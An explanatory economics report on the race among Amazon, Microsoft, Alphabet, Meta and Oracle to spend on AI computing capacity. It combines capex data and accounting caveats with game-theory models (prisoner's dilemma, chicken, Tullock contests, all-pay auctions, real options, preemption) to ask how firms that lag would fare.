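# Investment races in AI computing capacity and the fate of firms that lag

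## The AI compute buildout and the firms that lag in it

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for users. Most of the spending on it comes from five American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the parent of Facebook) and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, June 2026) puts the forecast for 2026 at $755 billion. That would be about 2.4% of American GDP. Telecommunications investment peaked at roughly 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, though the comparison is loose because the five companies spend some of the money abroad.

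Economic theory offers more than one reason for an industry to invest this heavily all at once. Every firm may have had the same good news about demand. Or firms may be in an investment race, building partly because their rivals are building. In a race, a firm that would rather spend less has to consider what would happen if it fell behind. Whether falling behind in compute would be fatal, as is often claimed, depends a good deal on what "behind" and "fatal" mean.

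### What a dollar of capex buys

Most of the money goes on computers. *Financing the AI boom*, by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, uses a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost of a new data centre and the equipment inside it for the rest. Company accounts are close to that. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* puts the share of short-lived assets in Microsoft's capex at about three quarters for the three months to September 2026. These assets are chiefly general-purpose processors and GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. *Follow the CAPEX*, by the industry analyst Fitzgerald (2026), reports that about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking gear with useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last between seven and forty years.

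So most of the money goes into things that wear out or become obsolete quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year, so firms would have to replace most of today's hardware within about four years. Unlike a firm with a lead in land or railway track, a firm with a lead in compute has to keep buying hardware to maintain it.

The short lives of chips also give a firm some room to change its plans. Asked about overbuilding on a July 2026 call, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that chips have relatively short lead times, so the company can slow its purchases of this costliest component if demand weakens. She said it can also stagger much of the building work (Microsoft, 2026). Purchase commitments limit this flexibility, and the limits seem to be tightening. Alphabet's commitments rose from $332 billion at the end of March 2026 to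 $924 billion six months later, when it had a further $152 billion in leases yet to begin and other obligations. Some of the purchase commitments run past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

### Who depends on whom

The five big spenders are hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. They rent computing power to other businesses and also use it for their own products. AI labs develop the most capable models, and some of them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their compute. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. All of these firms rely on chipmakers, above all Nvidia, although Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft now also design their own AI chips.

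Long contracts tie these firms together. According to its share prospectus, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Anthropic has also arranged to secure up to five gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips (data-centre capacity is usually measured by the power it draws), and OpenAI has agreed to take about two gigawatts, starting in 2027. Microsoft owns a stake in Anthropic and sells that lab's models and OpenAI's alongside its own. CoreWeave rents capacity to Meta and buys many of its chips on extended credit from suppliers, chiefly Nvidia. This is close to circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer.

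This makes it hard to say which firms are rivals. Microsoft competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for business users, and it also earns more when they grow. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier labs, but OpenAI accounted for much of the growth in its backlog of signed but undelivered business. The backlog rose 84% that year, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. The race, if there is one, may be among the labs, with some hyperscaler capex merely following their orders.

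### Capex by firm

In the table below, the annual figures, June forecast and 2027 estimates come from Wachter and Wachter. The last-quarter figures and October guidance come from Fitzgerald, who compiled them from the companies' earnings calls.

| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, October guidance | July–Sept 2026 | 2027, June estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
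| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | about 220 | 78.7 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 51.4 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | about 170 | 45.2 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 34.9 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | – | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 (without Oracle) | 210 (without Oracle) | 1,090 |

The four firms other than Oracle spent more in three months of 2026 than all five spent in 2022. Their guidance for the year has also risen since June, when forecasts for the four totaled $690 billion. Adding Oracle's June figure to the current guidance gives a five-firm total of roughly $785–805 billion. The companies have not given totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion, based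 on signed contracts, leases and growth trends. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms without Oracle will probably spend a trillion dollars.

The rows are not directly comparable, and Microsoft's is the most likely to mislead. Its 2022–2025 figures cover fiscal years ending in June, while the 2026 columns cover the calendar year, so the increase from 65 to 175 spans eighteen months. The row also changes how it treats finance leases, which accountants handle much like purchases on credit. Wachter and Wachter state that Microsoft's historical figures include these leases, but Microsoft's own reporting contradicts this. For the June 2026 quarter, the company reported capex of $41 billion, made up of $35.8 billion in cash payments and $5.6 billion in finance leases. The historical figures match only the cash payments, whereas the guidance includes both.

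Microsoft's spending growth depends heavily on whether finance leases are counted. In the September quarter of 2025 the company paid $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, or spent $34.9 billion with finance leases, the figure that Converge Digest gives. A year later the two numbers were $39.4 billion and $45.2 billion. Cash payments therefore grew 103%, which could be used to show that Microsoft was racing, while the total with finance leases grew 30%, which could be used to show that it was holding back. In July 2026 the company lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. Under accounting rules, that turns many future finance leases into operating leases, which capex excludes. The change therefore lowered the 2026 guidance to about $175 billion without altering what Microsoft planned to build. The further cut to $170 billion in October reflected a small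 but real reduction, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

The other firms' figures also differ in what they include. The annual figures for Amazon and Alphabet are cash purchases of property and equipment, but the $78.7 billion for Amazon's latest quarter includes finance leases. It also covers the whole company, including warehouses; the cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion. Meta adds principal repayments on finance leases, except in 2022. Oracle, whose fiscal year ends in May, leaves out chips that its customers pay for in advance or supply themselves. Wachter and Wachter estimate that at the peak of Oracle's expansion, its actual buildout will be 1.3 to 2 times what it reports.

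The table leaves out some of the buildout. CoreWeave, three other neoclouds and xAI (the AI lab that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026) together spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025. When a hyperscaler rents compute from a neocloud, it books the rent as a running cost, so the capex appears only in the neocloud's accounts. Capex is the best public record of the buildout, but a firm can have far more compute than its capex suggests.

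### A race or a boom

In an investment race, each firm's best level or date of investment depends on what its rivals invest. A boom can happen without this dependence, because firms that hear the same good news can all build at the same time, each considering only what the news is worth to it.

Wachter and Wachter model the pure boom. Productivity in the AI sector jumps, and the sector adds capital until the expected return on the last unit just covers its cost, meaning the return that investors require plus depreciation. In the simplest version of the model the best stock of capital is

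K = z × [αΩ / (r + δ)]^(1/(1 − α))

where z is the sector's productivity, α is the share of output that goes to capital, r is the required return and δ is the rate of depreciation. The remaining term, Ω, equals one when nobody expects another jump and rises with the probability of one. Nothing in the formula stands for a rival's capital. To justify the spending projected for 2027, productivity has to jump by a factor of about 2.7, and the two economists read that number as what the firms' own investment reveals about their expectations.

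The inference holds only to the extent that firms are investing because they expect a productivity boom. A data centre that wins Microsoft a customer from Google may earn Microsoft a good return while adding little to the two clouds' combined output. If firms build some of their capacity to take customers from rivals, or to stop rivals from taking theirs, their spending overstates the productivity they expect, and the inferred figure of 2.7 is too high.

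A race and a boom driven by demand are hard to tell apart from outside, since capex rises at all the firms in both cases. Executives' remarks don't settle which one this is. Hood said in October that Microsoft still has "demand that exceeds supply", as one would expect in a boom. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the moment a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and granted that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient. Amazon may be unable to wait because the customers are here now, or because a competitor would serve them if it did. A race is more plausible now than it would have been a generation ago, because the firms investing are few and each is large enough for the others to watch. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that investment in the dot-com boom came almost entirely from firms that used information technology, whereas the current investment comes from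 the firms that produce it.

A cleaner test would be whether rivals adjust their spending when one firm's spending changes for a reason that reveals nothing about demand. Microsoft's late deliveries caused roughly that kind of change, but $5 billion is too little to noticeably affect other firms' plans.

Two ideas from game theory make the definition of a race more precise. A firm's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every firm is making its best reply to the rest, so that none can gain by changing course alone. Suppose that two cloud companies, A and B, can each spend $100 billion or $200 billion, and that their profits in billions, after paying for the investment, are as follows (the numbers are invented):

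| | B spends 100 | B spends 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 100 | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 10, B earns 45 |
| A spends 200 | A earns 45, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If A expects B to spend 100, it does better by holding back, which gets it 50, than by spending heavily, which gets it 45. If it expects B to spend 200, it gets 30 by matching and only 10 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both spend heavily. Both firms prefer the first, but once they are in the second, a firm that cuts its spending alone drops from 30 to 10. "Equilibrium" here means only that the situation is stable, not that it is good. In a pure boom, A would have the same best choice whatever B did.

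### What it means to lag, and to survive

Much of the argument about holding back is over what that 10 represents. It could be a thin profit that a firm can live on for years or, in a harsher market, a ruinous loss. How the firm came to be behind also matters.

"Laggard" can mean a firm that spends little for years, one that starts late, or one that pauses while others continue. A firm that spends little, as Apple has, keeps its cash and rents compute or buys access to other companies' models when it needs them. A late starter can buy newer chips, but it has to build from nothing while its rivals already have customers. xAI, for example, was founded in mid-2023, and its capex rose from $0.5 billion that year to $12.7 billion in 2025. A firm that pauses, as Microsoft did for a time, still has its data centres and customers but risks missing growth that it can't serve. Evidence that one kind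 of laggard does well is little guide to how the others will do. A firm with low capex doesn't necessarily lag in compute, since an AI lab that rents everything may have the use of more chips than a company that owns its data centres.

"Survival" also has several meanings. At a minimum, it means that a firm pays its debts and avoids bankruptcy or a forced sale. A more demanding meaning is keeping market share. For an AI developer, the word often means staying at the technical frontier, with models about as capable as the best available, while for shareholders it is more likely to mean keeping profits. Microsoft is easily surviving by the measure of profit, but not as a developer of frontier models. In the September quarter of 2026, it earned $36.6 billion and revenue at Azure, its cloud platform, grew 48%, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Yet it pitches its own models largely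 on cost, and its coding assistant relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for frontier capabilities.

Heavy spending on compute can also threaten a firm's survival. Wachter and Wachter start from the premise that the big spenders risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in step with their capex. Alphabet is nowhere near bankruptcy, but Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that its capex in the September quarter was 121% of the cash its operations brought in. Alphabet also sold bonds and new shares that quarter. A firm that held back has less to lose if the expected demand doesn't arrive.

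## Why a rival's spending pushes a firm to spend

In the usual account of the AI buildout as a race, a few firms will collect most of the profit from AI, and a firm that holds back while its rivals build will not be one of them. Building is therefore a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, so every firm builds, and all of them end up worse off than if they had all spent less. Goswami (2026) makes nearly the same argument in *The AI Investment Cycle*, writing that a large firm risks its existence by falling behind but only its money by investing too much.

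The argument has two gaps. First, even if a laggard loses the prize, building may not be better, because firms that all crowd into the same market could lose more than the laggard does. Second, the builders are worse off only if they would have earned more by all holding back. If demand is strong enough to use all the capacity they build, holding back would have earned them less, and the buildout is an ordinary boom.

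Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, written when the whole cloud business was worth about $250 billion a year, is an early statement of the argument. It concerns the speed of building more than the amount. The essay argues that the only AI company in the world would take its time even if it were certain that AI would matter as much as the internet did. The company would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performs, put new power plants in the right places, and avoid committing to several years of capex while chips and models are still changing. Optimism therefore can't be the whole reason for the present pace.

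Sequoia attributes the rest to competition. When either Microsoft or Amazon escalates, the other has a reason to do the same. Scarcity adds to the pressure because land, power and generators bought by one firm are no longer available to the others. The urgency is greatest for firms just below the largest in size. The thought experiment is a good one, but a monopolist is an odd standard of prudence, since monopolists also build slowly to keep capacity scarce and prices high, which hurts customers.

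### What executives have said

Executives have defended their spending on similar grounds. On Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call, a Barclays analyst asked whether the industry might be overbuilt within a year (Alphabet, 2024). Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He argued that spare capacity would have a long useful life and that Alphabet could use it across its other businesses. This argument applies better to buildings than to servers, which account for most of the spending.

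Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that there was a higher risk in building too little and having superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people, arrive before Meta was ready. In the same interview, according to Sherwood News, he called an AI bubble "quite possible" and limited his claim about the risks to "a company like Meta".

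To illustrate Zuckerberg's reasoning, suppose that building too much would cost Meta $200 billion and building too little would cost it $1,000 billion (the second figure is invented). Heavy building then has the lower expected loss if there is more than a one-in-six chance that Meta will need the capacity. The calculation doesn't involve rivals, and a firm alone in its market could reason the same way if delay were costly enough. Rivals matter only as a possible reason why building too little would cost so much. Neither executive said how much his company would spend if the others spent less.

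Both men were also explaining heavy spending to investors, so their remarks are weak evidence of how large the two risks are. But the remarks do show that a firm can doubt the buildout as a whole and still take part in it. Goswami recalls that Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that the investment surge had "elements of irrationality" and that no company would be immune if a bubble burst.

### Prisoner's dilemma or chicken

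One would expect that combination of doubt and participation in a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. The table below shows a version for two cloud companies, with invented profits and A's listed first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B builds |
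|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 1, 14 |
| A builds | 14, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B restrains, A earns 14 by building and 10 by restraining. If B builds, A earns 4 by building and 1 by restraining. Building is therefore a dominant strategy for A, and likewise for B. Both firms build and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each by restraining. In the invented example from the previous section, joint restraint was stable because a firm that broke it earned less. Here a firm that breaks it earns 4 more, so each firm has little reason to trust the other's promise of restraint unless something enforces it.

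Now suppose that the market is too small for two large builders, and that each loses 2 if both go ahead.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 1, 14 |
| A builds | 14, 1 | −2, −2 |

This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. If A expects B to build, it now does better by holding back, since a profit of 1 beats a loss of 2. In each of the two stable outcomes, one firm builds and the other doesn't. Each firm wants to be the builder, so each has a reason to appear committed to building whatever the other does.

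The game of chicken also has a third equilibrium, in which neither firm knows what the other will do and each builds with a probability of 4/7. At that probability, building and restraining have the same expected profit, about 4.9. Both firms build about a third of the time, and each would then have earned more by restraining. So seeing every firm build at once doesn't prove that building was each one's best reply to the others.

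The two games differ in whether a firm earns more by building along with the others or by being the only one to hold back. Cutting the profit from joint building to −2 turns the first game into the second, but so does leaving that profit at 4 and raising the laggard's from 1 to 5. The common argument therefore depends on an unexamined assumption about how the laggard fares.

Goswami ranks a firm's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Building while the rival holds back gets 4, joint restraint 3, joint building 2, and holding back while the rival builds 1. This ranking makes the game a prisoner's dilemma by assumption, so it can't settle whether the real race is one. Goswami calls the ranking an approximation. One of his reservations is that a rival's lead can shrink a firm's later options, as talent and chips become harder to get. Another is that the case for heavy investment is weaker if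 each extra dollar buys less capability than the last.

Which game the firms are playing depends partly on how much capacity earns when everyone has it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that hyperscalers' capex is partly defensive, meant to keep business customers and partnerships with AI labs, and that defensive capex can still destroy value. Under the paper's test, each year's AI revenue has to cover the year's wear on the equipment, the running costs and the return that investors require. With a required return of 10%, $100 billion of equipment has to earn about $27 billion a year on top of running costs if it lasts six years, and $35 billion if it lasts four. Shorter chip lives therefore make the game more like chicken, because capacity has to earn more each year to be worth building.

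Market size matters in a similar way. In *Power Couple?* (2026), two AI developers first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. If the potential revenue is too small to support both, only one remains. If it is large enough for both, a firm that stays out gives up a profit.

A firm can also keep its cash and rent the computing capacity it needs. Its position then depends on whether suppliers will keep serving a competitor on reasonable terms and how easily its own customers could leave.

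Firms also differ in how large a loss they can bear. Sequoia suggests that overbuilding may be a rational defence, because only companies that could survive large write-offs can afford to join in. Suppose that A earns 4 when both build, as in the first table, while B loses 2, as in the second. A will build whatever B does, and B's best reply is to hold back, so the only equilibrium is for A to build alone. The same market can be a prisoner's dilemma among Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft while a smaller company with heavy debts does better to stay out. But even the strongest companies are now raising outside money. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the September quarter of 2026, according to Rijo.

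The results for that quarter roughly indicate what firms currently gain when they all build. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Microsoft's shares rose about 4%. These figures are hard to translate into a payoff because investors in Alphabet were also worried about slower growth in search, and any firm that builds quickly pays for its chips well before customers pay to use them.

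Demand is better evidence, and for now it counts against the view that the firms are playing chicken. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, showing that business spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Microsoft still could not serve everyone who wanted capacity. A market growing that fast has room for several builders. They may even all be better off for having built, in which case there is no dilemma. But the firms are now ordering capacity for 2027 and later, and present shortages are a poor guide to what that capacity will earn.

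A related model shows why chicken is a possibility for firms in particular. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study two countries that can develop AI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by

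(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

When this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller, joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, for example, the gain is 16, so joint caution is stable only if the countries put the danger, c, at more than 16.

In this model, a country's best reply to a rival that accelerates is always to accelerate too, because the rival has already created the danger, whatever the country does. Overbuilding by firms is different because the loss on an idle data centre falls mainly on its owner. A firm can avoid that loss by not building, even if everyone else builds.

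Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other abandons caution. Joint caution can survive if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if steady caution leaves the countries better off in the meantime than steady racing. Cloud companies likewise revise their plans every quarter in response to one another, which a payoff table with a single choice leaves out. The threat to accelerate is weaker when a firm thinks the next round might be the last.

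### How much to spend: the Tullock contest

Real firms choose an amount to spend, and building or not building are only the extremes. Economists often model such choices as a contest, in which all players pay for their effort and effort raises each one's chance or share of a prize (Aldasoro and colleagues apply a model of this type to AI investment). In the simplest version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each firm's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth V, a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, the firm's profit is

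V × x / (x + Y) − x

Spending one more dollar raises the first term by V × Y / (x + Y)². The firm should go on spending until that gain is down to one dollar, so at its best level

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

With n identical firms, Y equals (n − 1)x and total spending equals nx. Putting these into the condition gives V × (n − 1) / (n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V / n²

If four firms compete for a prize of $1,000 billion, each spends 3/16 of the prize, or $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. Each gets a quarter of the prize, $250 billion, and keeps $62.5 billion after subtracting its spending. If each had spent only $10 billion, they would have divided the prize the same way and kept $240 billion each. But at that level, any of them could have gained by spending more.

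The total is close to what the hyperscalers are spending in 2026, but only because of the value chosen for V. The prize in the contest is also fixed, so spending only divides it. Real data centres serve new customers as well as those taken from rivals.

How much each firm spends depends on how many firms there are and how decisive the contest is. An exponent r, applied to each firm's spending before the shares are calculated, sets how decisive it is. A firm that spends twice as much as a single rival gets 59% of the prize when r is 0.5, 67% when r is 1 and 70% when r is 1.25. With n firms competing for a prize worth V, each firm spends r(n − 1)V / n².

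| Firms | Decisiveness (r) | Each spends, $ billion | Total, $ billion | Each keeps, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 4 | 1 | 187.5 | 750 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 90 | 900 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 93.8 | 375 | 156.3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 234.4 | 937.5 | 15.6 |

As the number of firms grows, each spends less, but their total spending rises until it nearly equals the prize. A more decisive contest also reduces profits, even if the number of firms stays the same. With four firms, the formula works up to r = 4/3, where together they spend the whole $1,000 billion and make no profit. AI would be a decisive contest if most customers moved to whichever model was slightly better. It would be less decisive if they used several models or took whatever capacity they could get.

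The model has a less familiar implication for the idea that each escalation prompts another. Solving the same condition for one firm, with r = 1, gives its best reply to any amount of spending by its rivals:

x = √(V × Y) − Y

When rivals spend little, a firm responds to an increase in their spending by spending more. But the amount it does best to spend peaks when their combined spending reaches a quarter of the prize's value, and then falls. In the example with four firms, each firm's rivals already spend a combined $562.5 billion, well past that point. If they spent $30 billion more, the firm would do best to cut its own spending by about $10 billion, because each dollar would buy a smaller share of the prize. If they spent $1,000 billion in total, it should spend nothing. Rivalry makes all four firms spend far more than they would if they could agree on restraint, but a further increase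 by some of them should lead the others to spend less.

So the spiral that Sequoia describes needs another cause. A firm may take its rivals' spending as a sign that the prize is larger than it thought. It may need to buy land and power before they run out, or it may want to deter a rival by building first, a strategy called preemption.

The prize can also include business that a firm already has. Suppose that each of the four firms has $200 billion of existing profit at risk, and keeps a fraction of it equal to its share of total spending. Each firm then has $1,200 billion at stake, the $1,000 billion new prize plus the $200 billion it could lose, and spends $225 billion. It gains $250 billion of the new prize and loses $150 billion of old profit, so after its spending, its shareholders are $125 billion worse off than if AI had never come along. Defensive capex of this kind can still be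 the right choice, because a firm that spent nothing would lose the full $200 billion.

A laggard in a Tullock contest can keep most of its profit. In the original example, if one firm spends half as much as it should, $93.75 billion, while the other three spend as before, its share of the prize drops from 25% to about 14%. Its profit drops only from $62.5 billion to about $49 billion, because it has saved so much on capex. Spending moderately less than the best level reduces profit only a little. This assumes that the firms divide the prize. If the shares are instead chances of winning the whole prize, the laggard has the same average profit but will most likely win nothing.

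A firm may choose to spend less than its rivals because the prize is worth less to it. If the prize is worth $800 billion to one of the four firms and $1,000 billion to each of the others, the weaker firm's best level of spending is about $83 billion, while each rival's is about $208 billion. The weaker firm spends 60% less than each rival, although the prize is worth only 20% less to it. If the prize were worth less than about $667 billion to the weaker firm, it should stay out of the race. Low spending may therefore reflect a correct judgement of what AI is worth to that firm.

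### When the highest spender takes everything

In an all-pay auction, the firm that spends the most takes the whole prize and the others lose whatever they spent. A Tullock contest approaches this outcome as it becomes more decisive, meaning that a small lead in spending comes closer to guaranteeing a win. With two equal firms, no pair of fixed budgets is stable. Each firm wants to spend slightly more than the other until the cost of winning approaches the value of the prize. The loser would then rather spend nothing, which makes the winner want to spend almost nothing, and the bidding starts again.

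In equilibrium, each firm picks its budget at random. With a prize of $1,000 billion, every amount from zero to $1,000 billion is equally likely. A firm that spends $300 billion then has a 30% chance of winning, which is worth $300 billion, so no budget in that range is better than any other. On average, the two firms together spend the entire prize and make no profit.

If the prize is worth $1,000 billion to one firm and only $600 billion to the other, neither will spend more than $600 billion. The weaker firm stays out 40% of the time. When it competes, it spends as heavily as the stronger firm, and it wins 30% of the time overall. It breaks even on average, while the stronger firm makes an average profit of $400 billion. Total spending averages $480 billion, less than half of what two equally strong firms would spend, because the weaker firm often stays out and so poses less of a threat.

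In an all-pay auction, a firm that spends half as much as its rival loses that money and wins nothing, while a firm that stays out gives up only its chance at the prize. A laggard should therefore try to lead or spend nothing, which reverses the lesson of the Tullock contest. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of how often developers release new AI systems, where a firm whose rivals keep pace prefers to jump ahead or fall back.

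### Does the winner take most?

Which contest is more realistic depends on how markets divide the prize, and the cloud market has the longest record. The table shows third-quarter cloud market shares, with the 2026 figures from Haranas and earlier ones from Synergy Research Group's *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021) and *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
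|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| The three together | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Market in the quarter, $ billion | 45 | 107 | 168 |

Three firms have held a little over 60% of this market for five years, which supports the claim that a few firms collect most of the business. There is no sign of one firm taking it all. Amazon has the largest capex of the three, but it has lost seven percentage points of market share since 2021. A firm can lose share for years and still become much larger in a market growing this fast. The market nearly quadrupled over the same period, and Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in the latest year alone.

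Newcomers have also gained market share. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now has 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave have 2% each. But Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers will find profitability "a huge challenge" and that he expects consolidation.

Recent changes in cloud market share look more like a Tullock contest than an all-pay auction. Based on the October guidance, Amazon accounts for about 37% of the three companies' combined capex for 2026, Alphabet for 34% and Microsoft for 29%. Amazon has 43% of their combined cloud business, Alphabet 26% and Microsoft 31%. Amazon's share of the business is higher than its share of the spending and has been falling, while Alphabet's is lower than its share of the spending and has been rising, as one would expect if business gradually followed capacity. This evidence is only suggestive, because Amazon's capex includes warehouses,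 Alphabet uses much of its compute for search and its own models, and there are only three firms to compare.

The market for AI models is younger, and surveys differ on who leads it. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32%, Google 20% and Meta 9%. A survey by a16z, another venture-capital firm, put OpenAI's share of large businesses' spending on models at about 56%, with Anthropic and Google gaining at its expense. The gap may be partly because Menlo measured usage and a16z measured spending. Both surveys are too old to show who is ahead at the end of 2026, but in both, the early leader lost ground to firms that came later.

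Revenue from AI products has spread out too. At year-end, Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least ten products bringing in more than $1 billion a year and fifty bringing in more than $100 million. Leading in models may also be worth less than it seems. Goswami notes that models with freely downloadable weights have tended to match the frontier within about six months, which limits what the leaders can charge for a given level of capability.

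None of this rules out a future winner-take-all prize. Zuckerberg's case for spending rests on superintelligence, and the first firm to build it might gain an advantage unlike any in renting out servers. Market shares from 2026 can't show how likely that is. A firm that thinks it fairly likely could reasonably spend as if it were in an all-pay auction, even if its present markets reward spending roughly in proportion.

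## Building now or waiting

A contest model like Tullock's explains how much each firm spends, but a firm also has to choose when. A firm that builds early commits its money before it knows what the capacity will earn. The gain from delaying an irreversible investment until the firm knows more is called the option value of waiting. The term is an analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later.

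Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and will turn out to be worth either $180 billion or $60 billion, with equal probability. The firm will know which in a year. If it builds now, it makes $80 billion or loses $40 billion, for an average profit of $20 billion. If it waits, it builds only after good news, so it has an even chance of making $80 billion a year from now. At a discount rate of 10%, that chance is worth $36.4 billion today, so waiting is better even though building now is profitable on average.

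Half of the $36.4 billion is the original $20 billion average profit, which is worth $18.2 billion because it comes a year later. The other half comes from avoiding a $40 billion loss that would occur half of the time. The usual test for an investment is net present value, its expected earnings in today's money minus its cost. By that test, the firm should build at any cost below $120 billion. If it can wait, it should build immediately only if the cost is below $70 billion.

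*Real Options and Game Theory* (Weeds, 2002) gives managers three conditions under which waiting has this extra value: the future is uncertain, the firm can't fully undo the investment, and it is able to delay. The third condition is the doubtful one for AI, because a rival may build while the firm waits.

If a rival builds first and takes enough customers to reduce the good outcome to $130 billion, waiting is worth only $13.6 billion and building now is worth more, at $20 billion. A firm that is unsure whether its rival will build first should still wait unless it puts the chance above 72%.

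This assumes that building first protects the firm's customers. If the rival would build anyway, and the good outcome would fall to $130 billion whether the firm built now or waited, building now would lose $5 billion on average and waiting would again be better.

A firm with an existing business has more to lose by waiting. Suppose the same data centre costs $130 billion, so that building it now loses $10 billion on average. If the firm waits and a rival builds first, building later would at best cover its cost, and the firm would also lose existing customers worth $30 billion. Losing $10 billion by building is better than losing $30 billion by waiting. The project has a negative net present value only when compared with keeping the existing business intact, which the firm can't ensure by waiting.

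But if the rival will wait, the firm should wait too, because its option is then worth $22.7 billion. Two firms in this position can frighten each other into projects neither would have chosen alone. The argument for building now is also easy to abuse, because nobody can observe the business a firm would have lost by waiting.

### How early to build

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) works out how much sooner the fear of a rival makes firms invest when two firms can adopt the same technology. In an invented example, a data centre costs $208 billion today and 10% less each year. A firm earns $24 billion a year while it has the only one, and $12 billion a year once its rival has one too. Revenue arrives at the start of each year and continues indefinitely, and the discount rate is again 10%.

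The firm that builds second does best to wait until year 11, when the cost has fallen to $65 billion. Its profit in today's money is $23.4 billion, regardless of when the first firm built. The first firm's profit depends on how early it builds.

| First firm builds in year | First firm's profit, $ billion | Second firm's profit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.4 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 38.2 | 23.4 |
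| 2 | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 0 | 9.7 | 23.4 |

A firm with a guaranteed right to go first would choose year 5. Without that right, a rival could build before it. If firm A plans to build in year 5, firm B earns $40.8 billion by building in year 4 and only $23.4 billion by letting A lead. A would then prefer to build in year 3, and the firms keep trying to build before each other back to year 1, when leading earns almost exactly as much as following. Neither firm builds in year 0 because, at that year's price, following earns more than leading.

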